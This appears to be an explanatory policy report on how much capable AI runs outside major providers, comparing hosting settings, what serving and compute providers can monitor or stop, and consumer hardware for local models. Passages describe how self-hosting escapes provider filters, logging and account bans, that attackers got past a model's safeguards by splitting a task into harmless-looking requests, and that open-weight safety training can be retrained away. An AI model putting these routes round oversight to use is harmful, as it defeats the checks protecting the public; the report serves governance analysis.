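# How much capable AI runs outside the major providers, and what that means for oversight

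## What counts as running AI outside the major providers?

Most people who use an AI language model reach it through a company's app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which sends their question to a model in a data centre and returns the answer. A few firms carry most of this traffic: developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Many proposals for overseeing AI therefore rely on these firms to notice and stop harmful use. But people also run models on their own laptops, and organisations run them on their own servers, where no outside company sees what anyone asks. Nobody directly measures the total amount of this use, and published figures count different things under similar names.

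### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. The user's input is the prompt. The model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which average roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 750-word letter is about 1,000 tokens. Many providers charge by the token, so tokens are a natural unit for measuring use.

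Running a model requires its weights, some widely available software, and hardware with enough memory. Anyone who has all three can run the model without its developer's approval. The developer of a closed model therefore keeps the weights on its own machines or those of chosen partners, and outsiders use the model through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's gpt-oss.

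"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". Developers of most open-weight models publish the weights but not the training code or data, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, which also requires the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it on any input. The looser definition is enough for counting use, and even licence restrictions matter little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that limits on who may use a downloaded model are hard to enforce and that the developer cannot revoke existing copies.

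Two kinds of company can stand between a user and a model, and one firm can be both. A serving provider runs the model for others and returns its output. A compute provider rents out AI chips, regardless of what the customer runs on them.

### Seven places a model can run

Who can monitor a model's use depends on whose machine runs the model and who controls the software around it, not just on whether the weights are open or closed. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where people run open models: local hardware, general cloud services, and specialised model-hosting platforms. By default, the developer observes none of this use. If we add the two usual ways to access a closed model and separate the kinds of local hardware, we get seven settings.

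| Setting | Who can read the prompts | Who knows the user's identity | Who can cut the user off | Who can change the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer, for the account holder | The developer | The developer |
| Same closed model, resold by a cloud platform | Usually the platform and not the developer | The platform, for the account holder | The platform | The developer, by supplying a new version, and the platform, which deploys it |
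| Open-weight model served by a third-party host | The host | The host, for the account holder | The host, though other hosts may offer the same model | The host |
| Self-hosting on rented chips | The customer; by default not the compute provider | The compute provider, for the account holder | The compute provider, by closing the account | The customer |
| On-premises servers | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
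| Personal computer | The user | No outside company | No outside company | The user |
| Built-in model on a phone or laptop | The user, while the request stays on the device | Often the device maker, through the user's account | The device maker, through its software | The device maker, through updates |

"Can read" here means that a company has access to the text, whether or not a person ever looks at it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the standard limit before deletion on its API, with exceptions for enforcing its usage policy and obeying the law, and some customers negotiate zero retention. Since June 2026 the company has required 30-day retention for its most capable models because, it says, some attacks show up only across many requests. Even then, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored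 text by default, though a small group of reviewers can do so when, for example, automated systems flag it. "Identity" refers to the account holder, which is often a business that has built its own app on the API, and the model's developer may not know who uses that app.

Resale moves most of these powers from the developer to the cloud platform. Microsoft says that OpenAI cannot see the prompts customers send to the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts. Authorised Microsoft employees may read prompts that the company's abuse monitoring has flagged, and Microsoft may throttle or suspend an account. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that an AWS team runs and the developer cannot access, so the developer cannot see logs or prompts.

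These arrangements can change within months. In June 2026, AWS made access to certain models conditional on the customer's permission to share data with the developer. Under a later version of AWS's *Data retention*, that permission is a legacy setting and AWS shares no content with developers. For Anthropic's Claude Fable models, AWS instead keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them itself. Customers can also buy Claude through a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data, so knowing that a request went through Amazon is not enough to identify who holds it.

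When a model's weights are open, other companies can host it without the developer running anything. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of inference services, lists about twenty that offer OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They include specialists such as Groq and Together, but also Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a third-party host can be a large, well-known firm. A host has the same technical ability to read prompts as a developer with its own API, though it may choose to keep less. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, but exempts the gpt-oss models.

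The host also decides what the user gets under a model's name. It may quantize the model, which means storing the weights with fewer bits each, to save memory at some loss of quality. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that it may also train the model further, add safety layers or alter incoming prompts. In a small test reported in *DiFR* (2025), researchers sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public services offering Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with randomness switched off, and scored the replies against a reference version of the model. The scores varied substantially, and three of the services were further from the reference than the other two. This doesn't show that those three had degraded the model, because a harmless difference in how a service formats a chat can have the same effect. But it does mean that users of a hosted open model are trusting the host about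 which model is running.

Self-hosting means running a model on hardware one owns or rents, so the user doesn't have to trust a serving provider. Microsoft offers this alongside its ready-made services, by placing the weights on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages. A compute provider knows much less about how a model is used than a serving provider does. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), compute providers have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, from which they could probably recognise large-scale training or inference. Without direct access to the customer's code or data, they cannot check the details of a workload or block a particular model, though they can close the account.

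On-premises servers, which an organisation keeps in its own facilities, remove the compute provider as well. This leaves no outside observer, though an employer can still log everything its staff type. Running a model on a personal laptop, desktop or workstation is called local inference, and there may be no observer at all if the software around the model sends nothing out. Some people choose local inference for this reason. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, describes a member who used language models in therapy and needed local inference to protect patients' privacy. The developer also has less control over the model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot make users of downloaded weights adopt a fix, and that users can retrain an open-weight model to undo its safety training.

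A built-in model is a small model that the maker of a phone, computer or browser installs and runs on the device. As with local inference, the computation happens on the user's device, but the maker picks the model and controls the software. The device may also send some tasks to a data centre. *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Apple's system as deciding whether to process each task on the device or in Apple's own cloud, with no models for the user to manage. Only the requests that stay on the device belong in the last row of the table, and the user may not know which those are.

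### A wide sense and a narrow sense of "outside"

In the wide sense, AI use is outside the major providers whenever someone other than the model's developer serves the model. Every row of the table after the first qualifies. That includes closed models resold by Amazon or Microsoft, which is odd because the requests are still visible to a very large company, just not the developer. Anyone giving a figure in the wide sense should therefore state whether it includes resale.

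The narrow sense covers use where no outside company normally sees the prompts. This includes models run on on-premises servers and personal computers, and built-in models as long as the request stays on the device. Rented chips are a borderline case that also qualifies. The company renting them out doesn't normally read the prompts, but it knows who is paying and can shut the machines off, so rented chips are best counted separately where possible.

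An open-weight model served by a host is outside the major providers only in the wide sense. Much of the movement to open models may be to hosted ones, where a company can still read what users send and receive. Caer Sanders, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, runs open-weight models this way on other companies' clouds, pays by the token and supposes that many others do the same.

Hosts and API marketplaces publish token counts for open-weight models, but these counts include only tokens that passed through a company. They can be a very good measure of use in the wide sense, but they exclude use in the narrow sense, which leaves no record with a third party. Estimates of narrow use have to rely on indirect evidence such as downloads, hardware sales and surveys.

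### Share of what?

A statement such as "10% of AI use is local" is ambiguous without a unit. In an invented example, ninety people use a large hosted model for ten tasks a day each, at 1,000 tokens a task. Ten others run a smaller model at home with software that works through long documents unattended, completing twenty tasks a day each at 4,500 tokens a task. The home users are 10% of users and do 18% of the tasks (200 of 1,100), but they generate half of all tokens (900,000 of 1.8 million). If the home model needs a tenth as much computation per token, they use about 9% of the computing power.

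None of these four numbers is wrong, and their order would change if people used AI differently. Built-in models could reach a huge share of users through small tasks, such as summarising a message, yet account for very few tokens. People who use both a chatbot and a local model are counted in both groups, so shares of users can add up to more than 100%.

The term "computing power" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to calculations performed or hardware owned. Analysts often measure hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. A graphics card at home may sit idle for most of the day, while a data centre keeps its chips busy by processing many requests together. In that case, home machines will have a larger share of the hardware than of the calculations.

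The right unit depends on the purpose. Someone worried about misuse mainly needs to track a small set of dangerous tasks, for which tokens are a poor proxy. Computing power matters more to someone planning oversight through the companies that own chips.

Any share of AI use also needs to specify the total it is a share of. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* draws on requests to hosted models measured through one service, AI Ping, in the last quarter of 2025. AI Ping's users and tasks may differ from those elsewhere, so a percentage from this sample may not hold for AI use worldwide.

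### Capable by which bar?

A useful estimate of how much AI runs outside the major providers has to exclude programs that nobody proposes to oversee, such as those that suggest the next word on a phone keyboard. It can do this in two ways.

A relative bar compares a model with the best of its time. Without further qualification, "capable model" means one that matches the best closed model of at most twelve months earlier. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight or locally runnable model matching it. Which models count as capable depends heavily on the cutoff. Using data from 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models roughly a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, almost exactly at the twelve-month cutoff. At that date, a six-month cutoff would have excluded nearly all open-weight use, and an eighteen-month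 cutoff would have easily included the leading open-weight models.

An absolute bar tests whether a model can do a given task, such as summarising a contract or finding a flaw in a piece of software. Practitioners tend to judge models this way. Sanders finds open-weight models as good as strong closed ones for searching knowledge, summarising documents and making well-defined changes to code. *Open AI in the Wild* reports that members of r/LocalLLaMA thought open models could beat proprietary ones at niche tasks but generally lagged in overall ability. These are users' impressions rather than measurements, but they show how a model can be good enough for a task and still fall short overall.

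A model can pass either bar and fail the other. A model ten months behind the leaders passes the relative bar but may still fail at a task that only the best current models can do. A two-year-old model on an old laptop fails the relative bar, but it can write a convincing scam email as well as it could when its owner downloaded it.

The absolute bar matters more for misuse, because the harm comes from the task a model helps with. Developers already use such a bar. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If an open-weight model ever clearly crossed that threshold, a relative count would stop including it once the leading models had moved far enough ahead, even though its downloaded copies would keep the ability. Better defences may make that ability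 less dangerous over time. The relative bar is useful for judging whether the use that providers cannot see is keeping pace with the use that they can.

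## Which kinds of oversight depend on the companies that serve models?

Companies that serve models and companies that rent out AI chips are both chokepoints, meaning a government could reach most AI use by regulating a handful of them. A serving provider can read requests, but a compute provider usually sees only the customer and the amount of use. Someone who runs a model on rented chips avoids the serving provider, and someone who runs it on their own machine avoids both.

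### What serving providers can see and stop

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) catalogued the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock document for the models they serve. All four link requests to an authenticated account and cap how much each customer can use. Anthropic's limits, for example, ran from 50 requests a minute in its first tier to 4,000 in its fourth. A provider can filter a model's inputs and outputs, and it can slow, suspend or close an account that breaks its rules. Because the provider controls the machines the model runs on, it can also withdraw the model from everyone at once.

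Anthropic used these powers together against an espionage campaign that it described in November 2025. It noticed suspicious activity that September and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding tool against about thirty organisations. It banned the accounts and notified victims. The attackers had got past the model's safeguards partly by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests, so reading any one of them might not have revealed much. Anthropic could connect the requests because they all went through its servers.

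Providers can also reserve risky functions for customers they have vetted. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber functions. Companies that resell another developer's models can add their own controls. For certain models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, Google requires explicit consent from customers and logs prompts and responses for 60 days, regardless of the developer's retention policy. Google also scans images sent to Claude through Vertex for suspected child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filters.

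Even so, providers see less than they technically could. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded. Some cloud services go further and prevent their own operator from seeing prompts. Ansari considers routine inspection of individual queries closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and notes that how much of it privacy law allows is unsettled. The vendors also filter in different ways. Amazon sells a configurable filter, and Google lets customers adjust the thresholds for four categories of harm. Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers, while OpenAI's free moderation service works only if the customer's software calls it. A law that required only "output filtering" would therefore guarantee different things at different companies. Any estimate of how much oversight self-hosting removes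 should use this patchy coverage as its baseline rather than assume that providers read everything.

### What compute providers can see and stop

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers:

- **Securer:** protecting the systems and data on their hardware. This includes preventing the theft of a closed model's weights, which would otherwise let the thief self-host it.
- **Record keeper:** keeping high-level information about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident to a real customer.
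- **Verifier:** checking customers' identities and some properties of their work, such as whether a training run is large enough that the developer must report it.
- **Enforcer:** refusing or limiting service to customers who break the rules, or shutting down a system that spreads like a computer worm.

Other industries already have such intermediaries, such as airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and can deny boarding. But Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for frontier AI, and they expect it to affect only customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Their definition of a compute provider also excludes services that offer ready-made models, though they think the same roles could help regulate those services.

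Ordinary use falls far below that scale. Running a language model takes about two calculations per token for each weight the model uses, so a model that uses 30 billion weights per token needs about 60 billion calculations for each one. At a million tokens a day, a user would need more than 400,000 years to reach 10^25 calculations, the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A compute provider watching for enormous workloads would have no reason to notice this customer. A threshold low enough to catch them would also flag vast numbers of harmless customers, and the provider still couldn't tell from the amount of computation whether the model was writing malware or translating novels.

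Identifying customers is a more modest goal. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require compute providers to run "know your customer" checks for advanced AI development. Ansari describes the proposal as modeled on the anti-money-laundering system, in which banks must establish who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Ansari also notes that the idea is harder to apply to inference than to training, because training customers are few, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas requests to a model arrive in huge numbers and often come from other software.

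The US government tried a version of this. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. The department published a draft rule but never finalised it, so it never bound the companies, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule would have covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to domestic customers who use computing power at frontier scale.

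Members of Congress have instead turned to export controls, which restrict shipments of advanced chips to some countries but don't clearly cover a foreign customer who rents the same chips over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act was meant to close that gap. The House of Representatives passed it in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress and its supporters later reintroduced it. A measure like this could stop a foreign company from renting a large cluster, but it wouldn't affect graphics cards that people already own. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that unless many countries adopt rules on renting, customers can switch to a provider in a country without them.

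### Which duties depend on where a model runs?

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it professionally. Most duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, which must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

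The Act's stricter tier applies to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, which the Act presumes pose systemic risk. Their providers must test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The revoked US order used a threshold of 10^26 for its reporting requirements. According to Ansari, neither the Act nor the order imposes any duty based on the amount of inference.

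Deployers' duties under the Act depend on what they use AI for. For example, once the relevant provisions apply, an employer that uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants will have to follow its instructions for use, assign people to oversee it and keep its logs. These duties still apply if the employer runs the system on its own servers, but no outside company would be in a position to notice a breach. Someone who uses a model for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer under the Act.

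Self-hosting affects some legal duties much more than others. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and the results are equally useful whether people run it in a data centre or on a laptop. Self-hosting makes it harder to report incidents after release, because the developer has to find out about them first.

Training thresholds would also weaken even if nobody self-hosted, because better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that needs 10^26 calculations today would need less than 10^25 in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. The paper suggests that if this continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous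 model, governance based on computing power would probably become infeasible. Developers can also stay under a threshold by letting a smaller model use more computation on each answer, one of four workarounds that Ansari takes from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos.

### How ready are the controls on inference?

Ansari argues that regulation should therefore also cover inference, and assesses twenty possible controls. Six monitor use, for instance by counting tokens or tracing requests to an account. Seven verify claims, such as a claim about which model produced an answer. The other seven enforce rules with tools such as filters, rate limits and off-switches.

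Each of the twenty controls gets one of four ratings. Fifteen are "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Two are "near-term" and need roughly two to three years of integration or scaling up. Two "require R&D" because they are missing key components, and could take five to ten years. One is "speculative" and exists only as an academic concept.

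The fifteen were rated on whether the technology is in use, not on whether a regulator could rely on it. Reports of a model's test results count as deployable, for example, although no vendor gives outsiders a way to confirm that the results are genuine. Ansari also searched the vendors' documentation by keyword rather than reading it in full. Most of that documentation was captured in May 2026.

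A second rater, an engineer who had not worked on the paper, independently rated seven of the twenty controls. The two raters agreed on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53 unweighted and 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more heavily. With only seven controls, one changed rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13, so this is weak evidence that other people would rate the full list the same way.

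The more serious limitation for self-hosting is that every rating rests on evidence from commercial providers. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage and doesn't rate the controls for that setting. A regulator could therefore ask Google or OpenAI for the fifteen deployable controls, but the ratings don't measure how much control would remain if the same request went to a model running on a laptop.

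Ansari comes closer to answering that question by assessing each control against different adversaries, including users, who send requests to a model, and deployers, who run a service or product built on one. The table shows how many of the twenty controls Ansari considers adequate against each adversary. The second rater didn't check these judgements.

| Adversary's resources | Controls adequate against a user | Controls adequate against a deployer |
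|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High (such as a state) | 3 | 0 |

Ansari attributes the zero largely to a state's ability to host models itself, beyond the reach of vendors' filters and records. But self-hosting no longer takes a state's resources. Vendors' filters, rate limits and account bans also don't apply to a person running a downloaded model on a laptop. The nine controls in the first row mostly assume that a low-resource deployer builds on a vendor's platform. For one who doesn't, zero is probably a better estimate than nine. Ansari acknowledges elsewhere that licensing, customer identification and similar controls become less effective when the platform is the deployer's own laptop.

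### The argument that self-hosting undercuts this oversight

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) expected training to stay in a small number of data centres while inference spread to ordinary devices, helped by specialised chips. This would let "bad actors" benefit from machine learning without cloud services, "where harmful activity might be more easily tracked and halted". Hwang also saw a privacy benefit, since a phone that could sort its owner's photographs by itself wouldn't need to upload them.

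Hwang thought that makers might wire models permanently into chips, which would make faults hard to fix after release, and that regulators might respond by asking more of developers beforehand. Faults in open-weight models are also hard to fix after release, but this is because users control their own copies.

Lee Alexander's 2026 article *The Efficiency Shock in AI Governance* makes a stronger claim than Hwang, who described what better hardware might make possible. In Ansari's summary, Alexander argues that highly capable open-weight models have already made governance through computing chokepoints partly obsolete, because people no longer need a small number of cloud providers to deploy them.

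For self-hosting to undercut oversight through serving providers, four things have to be true:

1. People can obtain the weights of capable models.
2. They can afford hardware that runs those models well enough.
3. The users whom oversight is meant to stop actually switch to self-hosting.
4. No other control takes over once they have switched.

**Capable weights are available.** This premise has the most support. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that open-weight models remain close to the best closed ones and match them on several economically valuable tasks at much lower prices. Governments have had little success in holding such models back. Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that Chinese firms have kept releasing increasingly capable models despite US export restrictions, and that these models are far harder to contain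 than physical goods. In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to put some weights under export control, but its rule covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. For misuse, though, it matters whether a model can do the harmful task, not how close it is to the best closed models.

**Suitable hardware is affordable.** Low prices for open-weight models don't establish this, because they are usually prices for hosted access. Self-hosting requires buying or renting enough memory to hold the model, and the largest open-weight models need far more than a laptop has. Advertised prices can mislead even for hosted models. The same study of financial markets found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, had no clear economic advantage over competing frontier models after accounting for its speed and token use.

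**The users of concern switch.** This premise has the least evidence, and most of that evidence is about other users. Some US firms have moved work to Chinese models, but they did so to save money, and a firm can use those models without hosting them itself. Growth in open-weight use also doesn't have to reduce the use of closed models, since use of both grew after DeepSeek released R1. Ansari writes that oversight through platforms is losing coverage of "a growing share" of AI use, and offers as support that open-weight models are catching up in ability. That supports the premise about weights but doesn't measure where people run their models.

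Some organisations also have lawful reasons to want independence from a provider. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified networks cut off from the internet, with "no usage policy to negotiate". Heavy-handed use of providers as a point of control can strengthen this motive. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the US Commerce Department's ban on Claude Fable 5 damaged trust among AI users worldwide, even though the department later reversed it. Palantir, a US defence contractor, has urged its customers to use open-weight models so that they can "control their fate".

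People planning serious harm have an extra reason to leave a provider, since it might catch them. They also have reasons to stay, because setting up a model takes effort and the one they can run may be less capable. How many of them providers still catch depends on which ones leave. Suppose that providers would catch 60 of every 100 people who attempt a certain kind of misuse, and that 33 of the 100 switch to self-hosting. If the 33 are a random sample, providers will catch about 40. If providers would have caught all 33, the number falls to 27, but if they would have caught none of them, it stays at 60. The share of all AI use that moves to private machines doesn't show which of these cases is true.

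Banning someone from the best closed model can prevent harm even if they switch to a local model, where the provider can't see what they do. The local model may not be able to do what they wanted.

**No other control replaces oversight by providers.** Oversight could still happen before a model is released, through the hardware that runs it, or when someone tries to cause harm. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes argues that closing access to open-weight models would, on its own, push the security problem into "less visible and less governable spaces". Gomes compares weights to encryption, which spread as software, and contrasts them with centrifuges, physical objects that inspectors can find. The paper therefore favours controls built into hardware, starting with voluntary adoption on next-generation chips. Ansari also looks to hardware controls for models that no platform supervises.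 Chips already in people's computers would lack such controls, so the effect of the controls on self-hosting would depend partly on how long those chips remain good enough to run a dangerous model.

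## What does it take to run a capable model on your own hardware?

A machine that runs a language model needs enough memory to hold the weights, and it has to read them fast enough to generate text at a useful speed. For one person at home, memory capacity and speed usually matter more than the processor's computing power. These limits also explain why a data centre can produce the same tokens much more cheaply.

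### Memory size and memory bandwidth

A model with 30 billion weights occupies 15 GB at 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight. That fits on a graphics card with 32 GB of memory but not on an ordinary laptop. Most consumer laptops have only 8 or 16 GB, according to *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026), and the operating system needs some of that.

Speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read every weight the model uses. A fast gaming card reads about 1.8 TB a second, so it can read 15 GB of weights about 120 times a second. That limits one user to at most about 120 tokens a second, unless a technique produces more than one token per read. Reading the weights takes about 8 milliseconds per token, while the 60 billion calculations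 each token needs take 0.3 milliseconds on a card capable of 200 trillion a second.

Long contexts need extra memory. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token, the software stores intermediate results for each earlier token in the KV (key-value) cache. If the 30-billion-weight model has 48 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes each, the cache needs about 0.2 MB per token. A 32,000-token conversation would then add 6.3 GB, and a 128,000-token one would add 25 GB, too much to fit on a 32 GB card alongside the weights. The 32,000-token conversation would fit, but the model would run more slowly because the processor has to read the cache as well as the weights. Reading 21.3 GB per token lowers the maximum speed from 120 tokens a second to about 85.

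Some newer models compress the cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs about 280 MB of cache for 8,000 tokens. At that rate, 128,000 tokens would take about 4.5 GB, even though Kimi K2.6 is more than thirty times the size of the model in the example.

### Why a trillion-weight model needs 500 GB

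Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model: many of its layers contain a large number of separate blocks, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. At 4 bits per weight, the whole model takes up 500 GB and the part it uses for one token takes up 16 GB.

Kimi K2.6 runs much faster because it uses only some of its weights for each token. A machine that reads 1.2 TB a second could produce up to 75 tokens a second from it. If the model used all its weights for every token, as a dense model does, the same machine could produce only 2.4.

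Using only some experts for each token doesn't reduce the memory requirement, because the next token may need different ones and the software can't determine which until it reaches that token. Keeping unused experts on a disk would be very slow. Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* reports that the disk in Apple's fastest desktop read 11 GB a second, the highest sustained disk speed the reviewer had seen. Reading 16 GB for each token at that speed would take about a second and a half. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would help, but the model would still run far more slowly than on a machine that holds all of it in memory.

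Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit machines with a lot of fairly slow memory. IBTimes Australia's *Surface Laptop Ultra Review* cites a test in which a new Microsoft laptop ran a 35-billion-weight coding model at 89 tokens a second. The laptop's memory probably delivers around 300 GB a second. That would limit a dense model of that size to about 17 tokens a second at 4 bits per weight, so the tested model was almost certainly a mixture of experts.

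### Making models smaller and faster

Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, has the most direct effect on both limits. Developers often release weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, the 30-billion-weight model takes up 60 GB, which is too much for the gaming card. Halving the number of bits halves the memory and roughly doubles the maximum speed. In practice, 4-bit files are somewhat larger than a quarter of the 16-bit size, because they also store scaling factors that help recover the original values.

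The loss of quality at 4 bits is usually worth accepting. In *The Case for 4-bit Precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2023) ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with up to 176 billion weights. They found that for a given amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits almost always beat a smaller one at higher precision, while going to 3 bits generally didn't help. But they tested older models on short tasks, so the results may not hold for a model that reasons for thousands of tokens, where small errors have more chances to build up.

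Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its 671-billion-weight R1 model in January 2025, it also trained a 32-billion-weight model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the small model scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.8% for R1. Another model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead, scored 47%. Distillation thus preserved most of R1's score with about a twentieth of the weights, though small models tend to fall further behind on tasks that require broad factual knowledge than they do in mathematics.

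Speculative decoding speeds up a model without changing its weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, so a single read of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations triple the speed of text generation. The overall gain for a data centre is only 1.6 to 2 times, because the technique doesn't speed up reading the prompt. Speculative decoding helps when a machine is waiting for memory, which is most of the time on a single user's machine. The gain is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, because checking several tokens at once usually means reading more experts.

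### Which machines are on sale?

The table compares machines on sale in the United States in 2026. The last column is each machine's bandwidth divided by 15 GB, which gives the maximum speed for one user of the dense 30-billion-weight model, ignoring the cache and speculative decoding. The bandwidths are the makers' figures, except the one for the RTX Spark laptops, which is an estimate based on the type of memory.

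| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Maximum tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti (card only) | 16 GB | 0.45 TB/s | $761 | 30, with almost no room for context |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (card only) | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | $5,000 or more | 120 |
| Mini PC with AMD's Strix Halo chip | 128 GB | 0.26 TB/s | $2,700 (February) | 17 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | $4,699 (February) | 18 |
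| RTX Spark laptops | 128 GB | about 0.3 TB/s | $5,109 to $7,000 | 20 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 GB | 0.61 TB/s | $5,899 | 41 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1.2 TB/s | $11,299 | 80 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | $22,299 | 80 |
| HP ZGX Fury | 748 GB | 7.1 TB/s for a third of it, 0.4 TB/s for the rest | – | 470 |

Gaming cards are fast but have little memory. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, costs about $156 per gigabyte of memory, roughly four times as much as the RTX Spark laptops or the large Macs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* found the cheapest one at $4,999, not including the computer needed to run it.

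The machines with 128 GB are slower but can hold much larger models. Microsoft claims its Surface Laptop Ultra can run models with more than 120 billion weights, which would take up more than 60 GB at 4 bits per weight. A dense model of that size would generate only about 5 tokens a second, so in practice these machines depend on mixture-of-experts models. According to Android Authority, Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, uses the same chip as the RTX Spark laptops. AMD's competing desktop, the Ryzen AI Halo, also comes with 128 GB. Other manufacturers sell similar machines with AMD's Strix Halo chip. *Nvidia GB10-powered DGX Spark with 128 GB LPDDR5X memory* (Saha, 2026) reports a price of $2,700 for one of these in February.

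Prices for RTX Spark laptops vary widely even with the same amount of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Spark devices are now officially on sale* lists 128 GB models from $5,109 for an HP to almost $7,000 for an Asus with a larger disk. Mint's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra pre-orders open* (2026) reports that the cheapest Surface costs $2,599 but has only 24 GB. A 15 GB model leaves little of that memory for a long conversation, so the advertised starting price is a poor guide to what the machine can run.

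Only the last two machines in the table can hold all of Kimi K2.6, and it barely fits on the Mac. Users can also link several Macs. Digital Trends' *Apple’s M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026) reports Apple's claim that four linked Mac Studios run AI models up to three times as fast as one. Four Mac Studios with 512 GB each would cost about $89,000.

The HP machine is closer to a small server that sits beside a desk. Its fast memory, about 250 GB, is too small to hold Kimi K2.6, so part of the model would have to go in the slower memory. IT Brew's *The case for bringing AI compute in-house (and on a road trip)* describes an engineer who used one to run four models and more than thirty agents (programs that carry out tasks with a model's help) at once. By his account, they processed 11 million tokens in 90 minutes, about 2,000 a second. That total probably includes the text the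 models read as well as the text they wrote.

### How the memory shortage raised prices

These prices were much lower a year earlier. When Apple launched the previous Mac Studio in March 2025, a version with 512 GB of memory cost $9,499. Apple withdrew that option in March 2026, and when 512 GB returned in the autumn, the cheapest version cost $22,299. According to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026), the price of upgrading from 96 to 512 GB rose from $9.62 to $37.26 per extra gigabyte.

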